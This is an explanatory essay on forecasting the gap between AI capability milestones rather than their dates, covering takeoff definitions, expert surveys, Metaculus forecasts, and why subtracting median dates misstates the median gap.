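# Forecasting the gap between AI milestones instead of their calendar dates

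## What is a gap forecast, and why make one?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are usually date forecasts, which estimate the year in which the first system will reach a milestone. A milestone is a level of ability that AI either has or has not reached. A gap forecast estimates how much time will pass between two milestones, such as when AI can do all of a company's programming and when it outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work. A gap forecast can leave the starting year open, so someone with no idea whether the first milestone will come in 2028 or 2045 may still have a view on whether the second will follow within months or decades.

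Forecasters of both kinds usually spread their belief over many possible answers, in a probability distribution. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI development, published one in *AI Futures Model* (2025) for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC). AC is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. These dates are quantiles, and the 50% quantile is the median, the date AC is as likely to arrive before as after. Lifland's median is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date, so the median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland moved the median earlier, to mid-2030.

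### Takeoff, and where it starts and ends

The most debated gap is takeoff, the time from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers define its start and end differently, which changes its length.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

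Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. According to AI Impacts, a research group, his test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The result is a yes or no rather than a number of years. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose an earlier starting point for takeoff than Bostrom did. Davidson's takeoff begins once AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends once it could readily take over all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority. At the starting point, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy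 of about $100 trillion.

So Bostrom's interval begins about where Davidson's ends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, at one point describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's interval. Davidson's simulation gives a median of 2.9 years for the climb from 20% to 100% of tasks, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 90% chance of less than 12.5. Davidson separately guesses that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

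The length of the gap depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson's median is 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy, but 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research. AI research is probably easier to automate than most work, so the gap for research tasks starts earlier, when AI still gives researchers little help. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do most AI research.

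Christiano's test can give a different answer from the other two because it measures economic output, while they measure AI's abilities. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how AI might improve steadily for years while making up too small a part of the economy to show in the total. In an invented economy of 100 units, AI accounts for 1 unit and grows tenfold every year while everything else stays constant. Total output goes from 100 to 109, then to 199, then to 1,099. Output doubles within a year before it has doubled over an earlier four-year period, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test, although AI's growth rate never changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people rely too heavily on economic growth to judge takeoff. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI improves very quickly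 inside a laboratory that has not yet released it, Bostrom's takeoff could be well under way without showing in the output figures.

Which definition is best depends on the question. Christiano's suits someone who wants to know how much warning the wider world will get, and Bostrom's suits someone worried about what happens in the laboratory. But "takeoff will take three years" has no definite meaning until the speaker says what counts as the start and end of takeoff.

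### A ladder of milestones

Much of the recent work on gaps uses a sequence of four milestones from the AI Futures Project. Each has an informal definition and a more exact test. The tests hypothetically place a future AI in the present day, so the standard doesn't rise as real companies become more productive.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone matches all the company's human coders working without AI |
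| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of AI research and development, and human researchers become unnecessary | The AI qualifies as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, shows the research judgement of a staff in which everyone equals the best researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could do 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not all at the same time |
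| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI does the same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

The step from AC to SAR depends on what the project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Coding skill, by contrast, speeds up running the experiments. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so the gap between them can be zero but not negative. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the project's Brendan Halstead, mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The project still placed AC in the future at that time. If AIs reach the taste needed for SAR before the coding ability needed for AC, the last coding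 obstacle could delay both milestones.

Older figures often start from a different milestone. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025, used the superhuman coder (SC). An SC had to be as productive as a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times faster. The 2026 update describes SC as "similar but somewhat stronger" than AC. The gap from SC to ASI should therefore be somewhat shorter than the gap from AC to ASI in the same imagined future, and readers need to allow for this when comparing 2025 figures with 2026 ones.

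### Three clocks

Two years is a distance on the calendar. Forecasters often begin by measuring the gap on another clock and convert to years afterwards.

One such clock is effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If new software needs one operation where older software needed ten, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips. Forecasters measure the distance between milestones in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, a distance of four orders of magnitude, though Open Philanthropy's report gives one to eight as the plausible range. Dividing the distance by the average number of orders of magnitude gained per year gives the approximate time between the milestones.

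The same gap in effective compute can take more or fewer calendar years to cross, depending on how fast effective compute grows. In Davidson's best-guess case, crossing the four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years, or three years per order, if AI doesn't help with research or with the economy that pays for it. With that help, it takes about 5 years.

Effective compute has its own weakness, which is that it depends on an agreed measure of ability. Showing that new software is twice as efficient as old software means showing that it reaches the same ability with half the computation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead make this point in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, and add that treating training computation as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

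A gap can also be measured in research effort. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* first estimated how long each gap would take if only humans worked on the software. It then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up grew from the first value to the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap needs eight years of research at the human pace. If AI multiplies the pace by 4 during the first half of the work and by 16 during the second, the first half takes one calendar year and the second takes three months, although each half contains the same amount of research.

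Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as the effort going into the problem divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Better AI increases the effort, but the difficulty may also increase as the easy ideas run out. Equal steps in ability could therefore take less and less calendar time if effort grows faster, or more and more if difficulty does. Much of the disagreement over takeoff is about which will grow faster.

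### The case for forecasting gaps

The gap matters mainly because of what people could do during it. Between AC and ASI, researchers would have AI systems that are very powerful but not yet beyond human experts at everything. They could study those systems directly and put them to work, including on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that if abilities grow over years, there is time to watch progress, develop safety measures and adapt government policy, but if AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in weeks, there may be almost none. A forecast of when AC will arrive doesn't show which of these to expect. Two people can agree on 2030 for AC and still disagree about what governments should do in 2029, because one expects superintelligence in 2031 and the other in 2045.

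*Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues for measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do during it, rather than in calendar time. On that view, even a transition of a few days could be controlled if AI had sped up human work enough beforehand. That seems to be what matters, though useful alignment work is harder to measure than months.

A second reason is that the gap has some causes of its own. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, the date of AC depended heavily on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. After AC arrives, the results depend instead on how good AI's research taste already is, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the project. Evidence about coding can therefore move the forecast date of AC a long way without changing the expected gap much. Something like this happened in early 2026. Kokotajlo's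 median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gaps hardly changed.

The date and the gap are only partly separate, because both depend on growth in computing power and on how much AI speeds up research before AC.

### The case against

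A gap forecast depends on two vaguely defined milestones, while a date forecast depends on only one. Suppose reasonable judges could place the arrival of any milestone up to six months early or late. This hardly matters for a date fifteen years off, but a true gap of one year could be measured as anything from zero to two years. Forecasters can also disagree only because they define the milestones differently. Someone who adopts an easier first milestone gets an earlier date and a longer gap without changing any belief about how AI will develop. Davidson concedes in the Open Philanthropy report that there is no very principled way to choose the start and end of takeoff, and calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary.

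Uneven abilities make this worse. An AI may write excellent software but fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats humans in 80% of fields may be very close to general human-level ability or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Their reply is that "all tasks at expert level" remains a clear standard however unevenly AI approaches it. The ladder's exact tests also provide clear standards, but they are thought experiments. No one can send a future AI back to a company in 2025 and count what it produces, so people will have to use indirect signs to judge when AC has arrived.

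The more serious objection is the lack of a track record. No forecast of human-level general AI has yet come due, and Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 older predictions in which experts' answers looked no different from those of non-experts. Gap forecasts are even harder to check, because both milestones must pass first. None of the gaps on the ladder is complete. Some forecasts may never be cleanly tested, because the AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government intervened partway through a gap, it would lengthen the gap without proving the forecast wrong.

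Without outcomes to check it against, a gap forecast depends heavily on the structure of the model behind it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the AI Futures Project's model less on takeoff than on dates, and that he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more in the near term than new data. This proved right the following summer, when the group noticed that its model had allowed no time for retraining AI systems after each software improvement. Adding that time made the model's takeoff somewhat slower. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the forecasters warn that there may be similar omissions they have not thought of yet.

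## What gaps do people give when asked, and do those answers move less than their dates?

AI researchers have answered survey questions about the gap since 2012, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus have answered similar ones since 2020. If people know something about the gap that doesn't depend on the date, their gap answers should change little when AI surprises them and their dates change a lot. The survey answers seem at first to fit this pattern, but the Metaculus answers don't, at least over the months when a comparison is possible.

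### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

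The 75% depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, a field that aims to build human-level AI. Their median probability for thirty years was 90%, compared with 50% among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. The conference group also expected HLMI sooner, with a median date of 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups.

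In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and various colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences a harder version of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined HLMI more strictly, as the point where unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second milestone was machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces the full wording, in which "vastly better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. An AI no more capable than the first to meet the HLMI standard could therefore pass if its price fell far enough.

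The 2016 survey drew 352 researchers, or 21% of those contacted, and the 2022 survey drew 738, or 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey, from 2023, which drew 2,778, or 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the medians for the gap are based on answers from 213 to 371 people per survey.

| Survey | Date with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away at the time | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
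|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 10% | 60% |

Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier, but the gap medians didn't change. Researchers also gave the same medians in all three later surveys for the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten: 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Grace and colleagues call these results "remarkably stable".

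The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured dates and gaps differently. For the date, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so small changes of opinion affect the result. For the gap, they took the median of single percentages, which people tend to round. Someone whose opinion drifts from 10% to 13% will probably still answer 10%. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any whole percentage, yet every group's median was a multiple of five.

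Small changes in the percentages can also mean large changes in years. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, a median gap of thirty years. By 2022 the thirty-year answer was 60%. Nobody was asked when the chance would reach 50%, but a straight line between 10% at two years and 60% at thirty puts it at about 24 years. A curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off puts it as low as 17. These estimates are rough, since the two medians needn't come from the same person. By these estimates, the gap shrank by between a fifth and two-fifths from 2016 to 2022, while the date of HLMI moved by one year. The pattern reversed in 2023.

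The near-identical dates given in 2016 and 2022 may also hide movement, because each survey drew a largely new sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Some of that shift could come from the wording, since the 2019 survey defined human-level machine intelligence differently.

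### The Metaculus series

Metaculus collects probability distributions from anyone who signs up and combines them into a community forecast. Its usual starting point for gaps is "weak AGI", a single AI system that passes a fixed list of tests, which is a standard easier to meet than human-level ability at everything. Since December 2021, forecasters there have estimated the gap from weak AGI to superintelligence in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question set by the user casens (2021). An earlier question, Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, covers the gap from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle, which is an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world.

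The table gives the median gaps in months. The brackets contain the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the probability.

| Time of forecast | Weak AGI to superintelligence | Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | Median date of weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 48 | 20.8 | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 19.7 (4.5–119.1) | October 2027 |
| Early 2025 | – | 19.1 (5.0–97.8) | – |
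| Mid-2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | – | February 2027 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 22.4 (5.0–159) | October 2027 |

From November 2024 to the end of October 2025, the median gap forecast on casens's question fell by 9.4 months, or 22%. The median date forecast on Anthony's (2020) question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, ended the same period about two weeks from where it started. According to Metaculus, it had been eight months earlier in the middle of 2025, and the gap forecast was near its lowest around the same time. The gap forecast therefore had the larger net change over the period, the opposite of what we would expect if gap forecasts were steadier than date forecasts.

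Treating the date as a waiting time changes the comparison. In November 2024, October 2027 was more than 34 months away. A year later it was less than 24 months away, so the wait had shrunk by about a third, more than the gap had. But a wait gets shorter as time passes even if nobody changes their forecast, and a gap doesn't. The calendar date therefore seems the fairer comparison for judging whether opinions about the gap are steadier.

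One year in which the date barely moved doesn't prove much either, because it moved a lot in earlier years. Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reports that the median for weak AGI was January 2026 in July 2023, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. At the end of October 2022 the median was 2028, according to Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute. In March 2023 it was only a little over two years away, as Leong (2023) noted with concern in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Then it moved later again, to October 2027. The gap medians in the table start in September 2024, after nearly all of these changes, so they don't cover the years that would have best tested whether gaps move less than dates.

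Forecasters were also poor at predicting these movements. In a Metaculus question from 2020, users predicted the AGI date that top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When entries closed that April, the median prediction was May 2035 and the lower quartile was May 2031. The answer turned out to be June 2030. Extrapolating the movement worked no better. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a reader fitted a line to the site's AGI forecasts and found them dropping by about 5.5 years a year. At that rate, the forecast date would have met the current date in October 2025. That month, the median for the site's more demanding general AI question was June 2033, about the same as in March 2023.

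The gap forecasts are imprecise. In October 2025 their quartiles ran from about nine months to more than eleven years. A government planning for that range would have to prepare both for superintelligence arriving within a year of weak AGI and for a gap of more than a decade, and the range still leaves out half of the probability. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 12.1% on a gap of more than fifty years and 1.2% on a gap of less than a day. The date forecast for weak AGI was tighter in October 2025, with quartiles about five years apart, compared with more than ten for the gap. In proportion, though, the two forecasts were about equally vague, since the upper quartile was about 14 times the lower for the gap and about 13 times the lower for the wait until weak AGI.

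The starting point is also somewhat vague. In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, the user uganda asked forecasters how far historians would eventually backdate the first AGI. In September 2024 the median of 60 forecasters was about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, with a one-in-four chance of more than seven months. Backdating by seven months would matter little for a ten-year gap but would nearly double a nine-month one.

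### How the form of the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of two forms of the question about when HLMI would arrive. In the fixed-probabilities form, researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they gave the chance of HLMI within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers to both forms are points on a curve of probability over time, and a consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way.

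The researchers' answers depended on the form of the question. In 2023 the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. A year earlier the figures were 29 and 46, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The form of the question made a 17-year difference in both surveys, more than the widely noted 13-year shift between them. The shift is still real, because it appears within each form. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

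These surveys asked about gaps only in the fixed-years form, which produces later dates. If it also lengthens gaps, asking researchers how many years after HLMI they expect superintelligence would produce shorter gaps than the table implies, perhaps much shorter.

The description of the milestone can matter even more than the form of the question. In 2023, some researchers were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, while others were asked about every task. They gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116 and every task by 2047, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs first may have changed people's answers, or that only the question about occupations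 made respondents picture physical work or the actual adoption of AI. Sarma and colleagues treat the difference as a framing effect, which is the most likely explanation.

These dates also conflict with the answers about the gap. A 60% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, counted from the median HLMI date of 2047, suggests that AI vastly better than humans at all professions is more likely than not by about 2077. In the same survey, the date for a less demanding milestone, machines able to do all occupations better and more cheaply than people, is around 2116. Different subsets of researchers answered the two questions, and adding a gap to a median date gives only a rough estimate. Still, it is hard to explain why the less demanding milestone would come nearly forty years later if the researchers had a single worked-out view of what follows HLMI.

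Researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extrapolated from these estimates and got a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 from the question about all occupations.

The survey answers imply a gap of around two decades, while the Metaculus answers put it at about three years. This is more surprising because the Metaculus gap starts from weak AGI, which is easier to reach than HLMI, so it ought to be the longer of the two. Differences in form and wording may help explain the disagreement. Metaculus forecasters answer in months, on a scale from one day to fifty years, while the researchers responded to the periods "two years" and "thirty years". Who takes part may also matter,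 since Metaculus attracts people who have chosen to forecast AI, whereas a third of the researchers in the 2016 survey had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. No one has separated these influences by giving both groups the same question.

Individuals also give different gaps. Davidson guessed less than a year, but the contributor who reposted the Metaculus news at Lifeboat expected superintelligence five years after AGI. That contributor also kept to a 2029 forecast for AGI, while the crowd's forecast was 2026.

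### Knowledge, habit or rounding?

Researchers might have had a good reason to keep their gap answers the same. The gap has some causes of its own, so they could learn that HLMI is closer without learning anything about what comes after it. But the researchers who moved their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier had presumably just seen AI improve faster than they expected, and it would be odd if they learned nothing from that about how fast AI would improve later.

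There is also little reason to think forecasters understand the pace of AI well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on shorter-term political questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results don't directly test forecasts of the gap, but they make it less likely that the same kinds of people had the gap right all along.

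Evidence that AI will improve quickly after weak AGI should shorten both gaps in the Metaculus questions, the one to superintelligence and the one to a superintelligent oracle. Between November 2024 and October 2025, the first fell by 22% and the second rose by 14%. In October 2025, the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 months for superintelligence, although a superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions too. Different people answer the two questions, so the forecasts can conflict without anyone contradicting themselves, but shared evidence about takeoff probably doesn't explain both changes.

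Habit explains the oracle question better. It gained only nine forecasters that year, from 231 to 240, and its median stayed within about three months of where it began. The superintelligence question grew from 283 forecasters to 332, and its median moved more. About 1,700 people have forecast the date of weak AGI. These totals don't show how many earlier forecasters revised their answers, so they only suggest a link between activity and movement. Habit can't explain the survey results, since most respondents were new each time.

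Forecasters also have little to gain from revising a gap. The superintelligence question is set to resolve in 2200, and Metaculus lists 2300 for the oracle question. Either could resolve sooner, but only after both of its milestones have passed. The date question also formally runs to 2200, but someone who expects weak AGI in 2027 can hope to see a result soon. The longer wait may reduce the effort people put into gap forecasts on Metaculus. It doesn't explain why survey respondents changed their dates but kept their gaps, because they weren't scored on either.

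Round numbers look like the best explanation for the agreement between the surveys, particularly on the two-year answer. Müller and Bostrom also got 10%, even though they used an easier definition of HLMI than Grace and colleagues did, a different description of superintelligence, and a different set of experts. People may write 10% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. The middle half of the 2016 answers ran from 1% to 25%, so the surveys' medians agreed even though individual researchers did not. Rounding explains less about Metaculus, where the September 2024 median was exactly four years but the later ones are not especially round.

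A better test would need people who revise their forecasts often and questions they can tie to something observable. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute partly met the second need in a pilot survey. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios replace a vague starting milestone with a stated situation, but 18 people are too few to say much about wider opinion.

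AI forecasters could help with the first, since they can answer the same question every day. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But a gap question calls for a conditional forecast, because the forecaster has to suppose that the first milestone has already arrived. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

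## Why can you not subtract one median date from another?

The difference between a forecaster's median dates for two milestones may not equal their median forecast for the gap. Lifland warned against subtracting the dates in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. His median dates for AC and TED-AI were about 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years. Similarly, his median date for ASI was four years after his median date for AC, but his median for the gap was two years. These dates are older than those in *Q1 2026 timelines update*, but the mismatch doesn't depend on which dates he used.

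Lifland explained that "you're adding two long-tail distributions". A long-tailed distribution leaves some probability for values very far from the middle. For example, in late 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after 2085.

### Five possible worlds

Suppose a forecaster thinks that exactly one of five futures will happen, and that all five are equally likely.

| World | First milestone | Gap in years | Second milestone |
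|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 1 | 2028 |
| B | 2029 | 8 | 2037 |
| C | 2031 | 1 | 2032 |
| D | 2034 | 1 | 2035 |
| E | 2045 | 10 | 2055 |
| **Median** | 2031 | 1 | 2035 |
| **Mean** | 2033.2 | 4.2 | 2037.4 |

The median dates are four years apart, but the median gap is one year. The two median dates come from different worlds, 2031 from C and 2035 from D, and no world has a four-year gap. World B causes the mismatch. It is the second world to reach the first milestone, but its eight-year gap makes it the fourth to reach the second milestone. C and D overtake it, so D's date becomes the median.

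Subtracting one mean date from the other does give the mean gap, which here is 2037.4 − 2033.2 = 4.2 years. Adding up the five gaps gives the same total as adding up the five later dates and subtracting the five earlier ones, whatever order the worlds are in. If A is the first date, B is the second and E stands for the mean, then E[B − A] = E[B] − E[A] whenever both means are finite. A median depends on order, and sorting the worlds by gap can give a different order from sorting them by date. Other quantiles have the same problem, so subtracting one 90% date from another doesn't generally give the 90% gap.

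Subtracting quantiles does work in some cases. If the gap is the same in every world, or if a later first milestone never goes with a shorter gap, the worlds reach the second milestone in the same order as the first. For example, if the five worlds, ordered from earliest first milestone to latest, had gaps of 1, 1, 1, 8 and 10 years, the median second date would be 2032, one year after the median first date. This example assumes that early dates go with short gaps, which may not be true.

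The same problem arises in medicine. BMJ's *Middling differences* (2016) describes two cough treatments that both have a median recovery time of 15 days, but the median difference between them is 1.0 day.

Forecasters could avoid the problem by publishing means, but unlikely, extreme outcomes can shift a mean a lot. A 5% chance of a 200-year gap adds ten years to the mean. In the five worlds, stretching E's gap from 10 years to 100 would raise the mean gap from 4.2 years to 22.2 without changing any of the three medians.

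Davidson's simulation shows the same mismatch on a larger scale. It ran many times with different assumptions, such as how much computation human-level AI needs. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports the dates when AI could readily automate 20% and 100% of tasks, and the number of years between them.

| | Difference between median dates | Median gap | Difference between mean dates | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
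| Five worlds | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 5.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Davidson, AI research tasks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

In each row, the difference between the median dates is closer to the mean gap than to the median gap. This tends to happen when the first date is very uncertain and the gap doesn't depend much on it. A few worlds with very long gaps then reach the second milestone after many worlds that reached the first one later. This moves the median second date later, while the typical gap remains short.

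Adding a median gap to a median date goes wrong for the same reason. Lifland's median date for AC is 2032, and his median gap is 1.25 years. Adding them gives 2033 for TED-AI, nearly two years before his actual median.

### The same dates with different gaps

Finding the gap requires the joint distribution of the two dates, which gives the probability of each pair of dates. Separate forecasts for the two dates don't show which first date goes with which second date.

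Suppose the forecaster loses the table of five worlds and has only the two lists of dates. There are 120 ways to pair them, but the second milestone has to come after the first. So 2028 must go with 2027, and 2055 with 2045, which leaves four possible pairings. The original pairing has a median gap of one year. In another, 2029 goes with 2032, 2031 with 2035 and 2034 with 2037, so the five gaps are 1, 3, 4, 3 and 10 years and the median is three. The other two also have a median of three. The mean gap is 4.2 years in all four. Subtracting the medians gives four years, which isn't the median gap in any of the possible pairings.

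Without the pairing, the most that anyone can work out is a range. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) traces the general problem back to the mathematician Kolmogorov, who asked how far the separate distributions of two quantities limit the distribution of their sum. G. D. Makarov published an answer in 1981, and a version of it works for differences. Write F₁(t) for the probability that the first milestone has arrived by date t, and F₂(t) for the second. Then for any date t and any gap of d years:

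F₂(t) − F₁(t − d) ≤ P(gap ≤ d) ≤ 1 + F₂(t) − F₁(t − d)

Trying every date t and keeping the tightest limits gives Makarov's bounds. To illustrate the left side with invented numbers, suppose the second milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and the first has a 40% chance of arriving by 2032. Even if the second arrives by 2035 in every case where the first arrives by 2032, those cases account for only 40 of the 60 percentage points. In the other 20, the second arrives by 2035 but the first arrives after 2032, so the gap is less than three years. The chance of a gap that short is therefore at least 20%.

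These bounds are often too wide to be useful, as Kim (2014) notes in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions*. Kim studied how smoking during pregnancy affects birth weight. Researchers can estimate the spread of weights with smoking and without it, but they never see the same baby both ways, so they don't know which weights to pair. Kim narrowed the bounds considerably by assuming that smoking never makes a baby heavier. The rule that the second milestone can't come first narrows the bounds on the gap in the same way. In the five-world example, dropping that rule would allow median gaps as low as minus two years and as high as eight, instead of only one or three.

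Forecasters are better placed than Kim because they can state the missing pairing, which is part of their own beliefs about the future. Readers who have only the published medians can't recover it. They also can't tell from changes in the medians whether the median gap changed. When Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their medians for AC and TED-AI earlier by similar amounts in early 2026, their median gaps may have stayed the same, but the medians alone don't prove it.

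### If the second milestone never comes

Every world considered so far reaches both milestones. In other worlds, the first may arrive and the second never follow, because of a war, a permanent ban or a technical limit. A forecaster can leave those worlds out, which makes the gap conditional on both milestones arriving, or keep them in and count the gap as infinite.

Leaving out worlds that never reach the second milestone can give a very different answer from counting their gaps as infinite. Suppose we add two worlds to the original five, with the first milestone in 2030 and 2038 and no second milestone in either. Leaving them out keeps the median gap at one year and the mean at 4.2. Counting them as infinite makes the gaps 1, 1, 1, 8, 10, ∞, ∞, so the median rises to eight years and the mean becomes infinite. Subtracting the median dates gives a third answer, six years. The median jumps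 this much only because there are few worlds. In general, if a share q of worlds never reaches the second milestone, the median gap over all worlds is the 0.5/(1 − q) quantile of the gaps in the worlds that do. When q is a quarter, that is the 67% quantile. When q is more than half, the median is infinite. The mean is infinite whenever q is above zero.

A world where even the first milestone never arrives has no gap at all, so it belongs in neither calculation.

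*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the gap only for the 89% of simulation runs that reached full automation before 2100, but its median dates cover all the runs. This difference could explain part of the mismatch between 5.0 and 2.9 years, but it cannot explain all of it. Counting the gap as infinite in the other 11% of runs would raise the median gap to the 56% quantile of the finished runs. Davidson's 50% and 80% quantiles are 2.9 and 7.6 years, which suggests a value of about 3.5 to 4 years, still below 5.0.

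A cut-off year also removes long gaps more often than short ones. About a tenth of Davidson's runs reached 20% automation only after 2088, or not at all. A run that reached it in 2090 counts towards the gap figures if full automation took another eight years but not if it took another fifteen, even though progress continued in both cases.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient dies before the event they are studying, such as a relapse. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes one convention, which is to treat the time to that event as infinite. Another approach is to estimate the chance of the event as if nothing else could happen to the patient first. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer to the second approach, since they exclude any slowdown by governments.

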